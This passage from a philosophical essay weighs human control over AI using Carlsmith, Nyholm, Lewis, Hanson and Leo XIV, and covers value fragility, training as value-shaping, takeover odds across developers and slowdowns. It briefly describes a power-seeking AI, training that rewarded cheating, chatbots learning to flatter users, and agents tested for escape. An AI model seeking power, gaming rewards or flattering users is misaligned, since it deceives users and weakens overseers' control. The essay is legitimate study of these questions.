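In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith called this outlook "deep atheism". Deep atheists believe that no good God stands behind nature, so nobody can count on nature to make things go well. They don't trust intelligence to do so either. Making a chess program better at chess doesn't give it the goal of helping the poor, and they expect a far more intelligent AI to go on pursuing whatever it already values. They also distrust competition, because the most powerful win whether or not they are good. If nothing else can be trusted, a good future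 seems to require someone with the right values to steer it.

The first part of this resembles Blumenberg's idea of self-assertion in a world without guarantees. The distrust of intelligence is new, since Bacon expected sound reason to govern how people used their power.

Deep atheists tend to add that values are fragile, meaning that a small difference between two sets of values can become enormous when someone has the power to act on them fully. Suppose one person values music, and another values music that somebody hears. Today they would both give money to the same orchestra. But with power over all the matter in the galaxy, the first would fill it with loudspeakers and leave no room for an audience, a result the second would find worthless.

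Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is not conclusive, and some small differences stay small. If one person gives each unit of music 51 points and each garden 49, and another does the reverse, the second would still rate a galaxy of only music at 49/51, or about 96%, of the best possible result.

The AI that Yudkowsky fears reasons in the same way. Whatever its goals, it can't count on anyone else to achieve them, so it tries to gain power. Carlsmith makes the uncomfortable point that this applies to people too. Those who worry about AI usually treat humanity as one team, but if small differences in values are so dangerous, people should also fear what their best friends would do with unlimited power.

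This is an analysis of ideas, and it doesn't show how many people in AI safety hold them. Carlsmith thinks something like deep atheism is plausible, and he warns against calling a claim false because someone could use it to justify terrible things. He looks to ordinary ethics for limits on control. People don't think they may take over a neighbour's backyard to put it to better use if he spends his weekends there on a pointless hobby, but they would stop him if he were torturing someone there. He would also like people to enjoy encountering things they don't control, as many environmentalists do.

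He would still keep a good deal of control. Smallpox was natural, and he is glad that people got rid of it. He also uses the example of Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among grizzly bears and was eaten by one, to show that respecting a different kind of creature doesn't make it safe.

Carlsmith's rule about backyards works best when neighbours are roughly equal in strength. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he criticises the economist Robin Hanson for assuming that laws would go on protecting people after AIs had gained most of the physical power. His own appeal to tolerance faces a similar difficulty. It gives people a good reason to limit what they do to weaker AI systems, but it can't by itself make a stronger system limit what it does to people.

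### When more control is worse

In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) objects to the common assumption that more control over AI is always better, which he finds in both Bostrom and Russell. He argues that some kinds of control are bad in the rest of life. For example, a man who decides everything his wife does wrongs her, even if his decisions are kind.

Nyholm thinks it might be bad in itself to want complete control over humanoid robots, because this would represent something bad. A humanlike robot that obeys every order looks like a slave, even if it feels nothing. But he allows that control over some kinds of AI could be a form of self-control, which is usually a virtue. An example might be an artificial arm that uses AI to interpret its wearer's nerve signals.

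In a 2023 reply, Vacek objects that people often have considerable control over others without doing anything wrong. A parent straps a toddler into a car seat, and a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. If such control isn't always wrong, then a robot that merely represents it needn't be wrong either. Nyholm could answer that the control in these cases is temporary and that the patient agreed to the operation, whereas control over a household robot is meant to be permanent. But to explain why this matters, he would probably have to discuss what the robot is, as well as what it looks like.

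People disagree most about whether controlling AI systems could wrong them. Leo XIV writes that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and have no conscience. If he is right, controlling them does not wrong them, though people who get used to giving orders to humanlike machines might become worse at dealing with each other. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may at some point be beings whose interests matter morally, and that developers already do things to them that nobody would accept if done to people.

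### A thermostat, a child and a trained system

Suppose a landlord sets the heating in thirty flats from his phone. The thermostats have no wishes, so he can't wrong them by changing the setting. Lewis's point about power still applies, because by controlling the heating the landlord also has power over thirty households. If he chooses 15 °C to save money, the tenants are cold. The harm comes from who has the control, so the tenants could solve the problem by getting their own dials or a legal right to 20 °C, without reducing human control over the temperature.

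Parents can't avoid shaping a child. As Carlsmith puts it, a very young child is somewhere between a lump of clay and a finished person, so parents can't simply defer to what the child already thinks about sharing. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country. Lewis thinks the father is passing on the truth as he sees it if he believes this, but making propaganda if he merely finds the belief useful.

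But the father's sincerity doesn't protect his son much, because the son hears the same words and may die in the same battle whether or not his father means them. Limits on parents' power protect children better. Children have friends and teachers, learn to argue back, and usually outlive their parents. The method used to change someone's values also matters. Carlsmith would let someone try to change his with arguments and thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

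AI developers adjust something like neurons all the time, but some reply that they are creating a new mind with good values, not altering an existing one. Carlsmith thinks this would be a real difference. In his example, someone can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy. Choosing Bob doesn't enslave him, because he acts on his own motives, just as he would if he had got them by accident. Breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and changing her brain until she is like Bob would be different, because Alice already exists and has motives of her own.

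Training could both give a system aims and change the aims it already has, since a system might develop aims partway through that later training removes. If the system has no moral status, removing them is no worse than resetting a thermostat. If it does, whether removing them is acceptable may depend on what they are. Carlsmith imagines a dart that would permanently make its target gentle. He thinks it would be right to fire it at a Nazi about to shoot five children, but he would not use it on a law-abiding woman who likes to stack boxes of paperclips in her backyard. By the same reasoning, developers could remove a system's wish to kill people, but they would need a stronger justification for making a harmless system share all their tastes.

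A system that outlasted its makers would make Lewis's fear about generations more likely to come true. A few people's views from the 2020s might still determine in 2200 who gets a loan or what children learn about history. At present, though, companies replace their leading models after a year or less, much faster than children replace their parents. But developers increasingly use existing models to help build new ones, and values could pass from one model to the next without anyone noticing.

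The makers could give later generations the means to change such a system. Whoever held those means would have power over everyone who relied on the system, so the makers would also have to decide who should get them and how others could take them back. This arrangement leaves future people more room to choose than perfect training would, even if that training instilled excellent values.

### If developers decline to choose

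Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving a system's values alone, because they still have to choose what data to train it on and which answers to reward. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for keeping users in conversation, and people talk longer to a chatbot that agrees with them. The training will teach the chatbot to flatter users, although nobody at the company wanted that. Similarly, before the July incident, training rewarded cheating that OpenAI had not chosen to encourage.

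Lewis complained that chance would decide what the Conditioners wanted. But chance has even more influence if developers refuse to choose, since competition and accident then determine what the system does, without anyone's benevolence or good sense to guide it. Carlsmith argues more generally that if one group stops influencing the values of the future, other people or blind natural processes will influence them instead. Other people have no better claim to that influence, and natural processes have produced parasitic wasps as well as human kindness. He thinks stepping back is often wise but not automatically more legitimate.

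Hanson makes the best case for giving up control. In Carlsmith's account, Hanson argues that human values have always drifted, mostly for reasons that have little to do with better arguments, and would keep drifting without AI. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't permanently set our values. People may just be more hostile to strange machines than to strange descendants.

Carlsmith answers that being glad proves very little, because creatures that loved causing pain would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would have regretted fixing our values. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it. If so, forcing his view on later ages would have been a mistake by his own standards. This gives people a reason to leave their descendants free to argue and change their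 minds, but not to accept whatever values competition produces.

Much of AI safety also doesn't require any view about the values of the distant future. As Carlsmith says, people with almost any philosophy object to being killed. A villager who builds a fence to keep out bears isn't trying to master nature, and a developer who keeps its agents off other companies' servers has a similarly limited goal. Both can say what would count as success, unlike anyone planning to make the whole future go well, who would always have something more to control.

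Even a goal as limited as preventing an AI takeover can require people to look beyond their own systems. Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 1% chance every year of irrecoverably losing control of their systems. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one developer makes its own systems perfectly safe, the figure only falls to about 17%, so a developer who wants only to prevent a takeover still has to care about what the other nineteen are doing.

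### Slowing down

One way to deal with all twenty is to slow them down. Leo XIV describes adopting AI more slowly as a way of caring for the human family, and he wants politicians who can slow things down when everything is speeding up. Slowing down is in one respect the opposite of mastery, because people who do it accept having less power over nature for a while.

But slowing down can also increase control, because it gives people more time to find their mistakes. Jonas wanted something like this when he called for power over humanity's own power.

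A company that delays its own work exercises something like Nyholm's self-control, but a government that forces companies to stop is controlling other people. Lewis warned that even public control of science would mean the power of a government over its people. To enforce a worldwide limit, inspectors would have to know where the largest computers are and what they are used for. Such monitoring could be worth accepting, but an agency with so much information might be hard to get rid of.

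An agreement can be closer to self-control than to domination if the people it binds have accepted it, as the owners of the two ski resorts might accept a ban on snow cannons. But an agreement to slow down AI can also harm people who never accepted it. Suppose AI would soon help to produce a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a slowdown delays it by two years, leading to 200,000 deaths. If the slowdown also cuts the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million lives on average among people now alive. With a much smaller effect on the risk of extinction, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows the real figures, so whoever orders a slowdown is taking that risk on behalf of everyone else.

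The condition for ending the slowdown also matters. Companies could agree to wait until independent testers have spent six months trying and failing to make their agents escape, which anyone could check. Carlsmith hopes that civilisation will become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its future. That would leave the most options open, and he wants the process to be fair and inclusive. But wisdom is much harder to test than whether an agent can escape, and anyone with the authority to decide that humanity was still not wise enough could keep that authority for a very long time.
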